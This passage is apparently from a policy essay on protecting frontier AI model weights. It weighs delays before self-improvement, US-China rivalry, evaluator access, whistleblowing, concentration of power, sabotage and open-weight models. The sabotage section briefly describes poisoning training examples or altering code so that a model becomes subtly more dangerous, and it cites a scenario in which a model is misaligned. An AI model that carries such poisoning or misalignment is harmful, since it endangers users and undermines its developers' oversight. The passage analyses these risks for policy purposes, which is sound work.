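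Companies have begun to accept short delays. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic has committed to try 14 days. Lifland's group predicts that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the longer wait would postpone it by about two months. The model behind these predictions is uncertain, but both predicted delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

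Some critics think good security might speed up the AI race. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* describes a hypothetical world in which anyone can steal any model as soon as it exists. Nobody would then gain an advantage from paying to train one, so few would try. If that is right, security makes AI development more attractive by letting developers keep their models to themselves.

The recent past doesn't fit Jordan's extreme case. American companies kept investing heavily in data centers in years when, by RAND's account, capable states could probably have stolen their models. These companies earn money by running models for customers, and a stolen copy in Beijing doesn't necessarily take those customers away. Jordan's point may apply more to a government that wants a model purely for military advantage. But relying on theft to discourage such a project would also give dangerous models to whoever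 stole them.

Protecting weights makes it less risky for the leader in AI development to slow down, but it also increases the reward for moving fast. Security alone is therefore not enough reason to assume that a leader would use its time well. That assumption needs other support, such as a law or an agreement that requires the delay.

### Does talk of theft harden the rivalry?

The Chinese state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's essay a "self-serving bid for profit," according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The Global Times, another state paper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and keep an American monopoly, in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at Trivium,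 says that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He agrees that America can't just stop, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. If Chinese leaders believe that Americans want permanent superiority, they have more reason to spend on their own AI and on espionage, and less reason to trust an offer to slow down together.

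Protecting weights is probably the least provocative item on Amodei's list. It takes nothing that China has a right to, whereas a ban on chip sales limits what Chinese companies can build. A developer can also prepare for a capable attacker without accusing any particular country. RAND, for example, defined attackers by their skill and budget. The accusations come mostly from politicians and executives who want support for spending or export controls.

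Some evidence also suggests that harsh language and cooperation can coexist. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments planned an AI dialogue to start in November, despite their dispute over distillation. Anthropic argues that a larger American lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Nobody has tested that claim, and a government that believes it is falling behind might prefer to catch up before negotiating.

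### Who gets shut out

Strict security can keep out people who would make a developer safer. *Implications of the AI security gap* warns that protecting against states would slow safety research a lot, along with capabilities work. The extra months gained by preventing theft are less useful if researchers spend them waiting for approvals.

Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, but each evaluator is one more person whom a foreign service could bribe. A company can reduce this risk by giving evaluators its logs, internal documents and a restricted interface to the model, but no way to copy the weights. That is probably enough to check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need closer access, and a company that wants few people near its weights will tend to give that access to its own staff.

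A program that looks for disloyal employees will watch for people who collect confidential documents or contact outsiders, so it could also flag whistleblowers, who may do both. In *AI 2027*, the public learns from a leaked memo that OpenBrain's model is misaligned. Such a leak doesn't involve releasing weights, so a company could guard its weights strictly and still let staff report safety problems to regulators. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who do so. Security and whistleblowing conflict more when companies also guard their methods and test results against spies.

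Secrecy can also concentrate power. If only a few people can use the most capable model, whoever directs them has an advantage over everyone else. Kumari notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman counts one person or company having too much power among the two major risks of AI. Government protection may only move that power to officials. A summary of a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, calls government involvement probably necessary but says it carries its own risks.

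The June 2026 export control on foreigners' use of Anthropic's models is an example of what officials can do. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

Weak security is a poor remedy for concentrated power, however, because it lets the most capable thieves take the model. Rules that require two people to approve access can restrain executives as well as spies, provided the executives can't waive them. People who fear a seizure of power more than misalignment also have a reason to prefer several well-protected developers to one secret national project, and RAND's security levels are compatible with either arrangement.

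### Sabotage instead of theft

A rival that can't steal a model may try to sabotage it. Sabotage requires moving much less data than theft, since the saboteur only has to get something small into the data center, such as a changed line of code or some poisoned training examples. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop that. *Implications of the AI security gap* calls sabotage "sufficient for catastrophe."

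Sabotage could affect alignment in two ways. If an attacker wrecks a training run, the developer loses months, which is a kind of slowdown for everyone. If the attacker changes the model subtly, the developer may release something more dangerous than it intended. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count on the threat of delay to deter a race, but no one can be sure that an attacker will only cause delay.

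Better protection against theft might make sabotage more tempting, because a state that expects to steal a model has a reason not to damage it. But isolated networks, screened staff and approved software make both theft and sabotage harder. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance, so the participants evidently did not expect technical defenses to be enough.

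### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open-weight models reject the idea that safety depends on keeping weights secret. They want outsiders to be able to study models directly and the technology to belong to more than a few companies. Safety research already benefits from open weights. For example, Rinberg and colleagues used four open-weight models to test their method for detecting weight theft.

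The Trump administration's 2025 Action Plan makes a similar case. In the text held by AGORA, the administration says that startups need models they can use flexibly, many businesses have data too sensitive to send to another company, and academics often need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. It also thinks open models could become world standards and so have strategic value. China has an early advantage here, since roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium podcast.

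The same plan calls for protecting American developers from spies. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed this as a national security imperative. The two policies are consistent if the aim is to let developers decide what happens to their models, because theft takes that decision away. They fit together less well if the aim is to keep powerful AI from China, because a company could spend heavily to protect a model and then publish it a few months later.

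In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei calls open weights without dangerous capabilities a public good and denies that Anthropic ever sought to ban them. It is sensible to release or secure weights depending on whether the model has dangerous capabilities, but people still have to agree on which capabilities are dangerous and test for them before release, because a mistaken release can't be undone.

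For many models, open-weight advocates can still fairly ask why anyone should pay for SL5 if a comparable model will be free four months later. But four months can matter a great deal when a model finds software flaws as Mythos does, because defenders can use that time to repair them before every attacker has the same tool. For alignment, four months help only if the leader learns something in that time that also makes the followers' models safer, and the followers adopt it.

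### What evidence could settle

It should soon become clearer how much of China's progress depends on copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts and other developers do the same, the Chinese lag should grow from about seven months toward 13. The lag would then be more valuable to protect, because a theft would do more damage. If the lag stays the same, Chinese companies probably depend less on American models than ChinaTalk believes, or have found ways around the safeguards.

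Nobody knows how long alignment will take. Amodei hopes for large gains in a year or two, while Lifland expects it to take many years. Developers could test whether safety methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next, and embedded evaluators could report the results. Repeated failures would support Lifland's view that no national lead is long enough.

It is easier to observe whether companies would use a secure lead to be more cautious. For example, Anthropic could extend its 14-day trial as its lead grows, or abandon it when a competitor gets close. The evaluators could also measure how much security restrictions slow safety research by timing the same experiment with and without them.

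How often weights are stolen is the hardest to establish. Full answers to Khanna's letters would help, as would intelligence about whether foreign developers are running American models. A confirmed theft would strengthen the case for security, but a lack of confirmed cases proves little. The best public evidence about the effect on rivalry will be whether the American and Chinese governments can reach any verifiable agreement while both still guard their best models.
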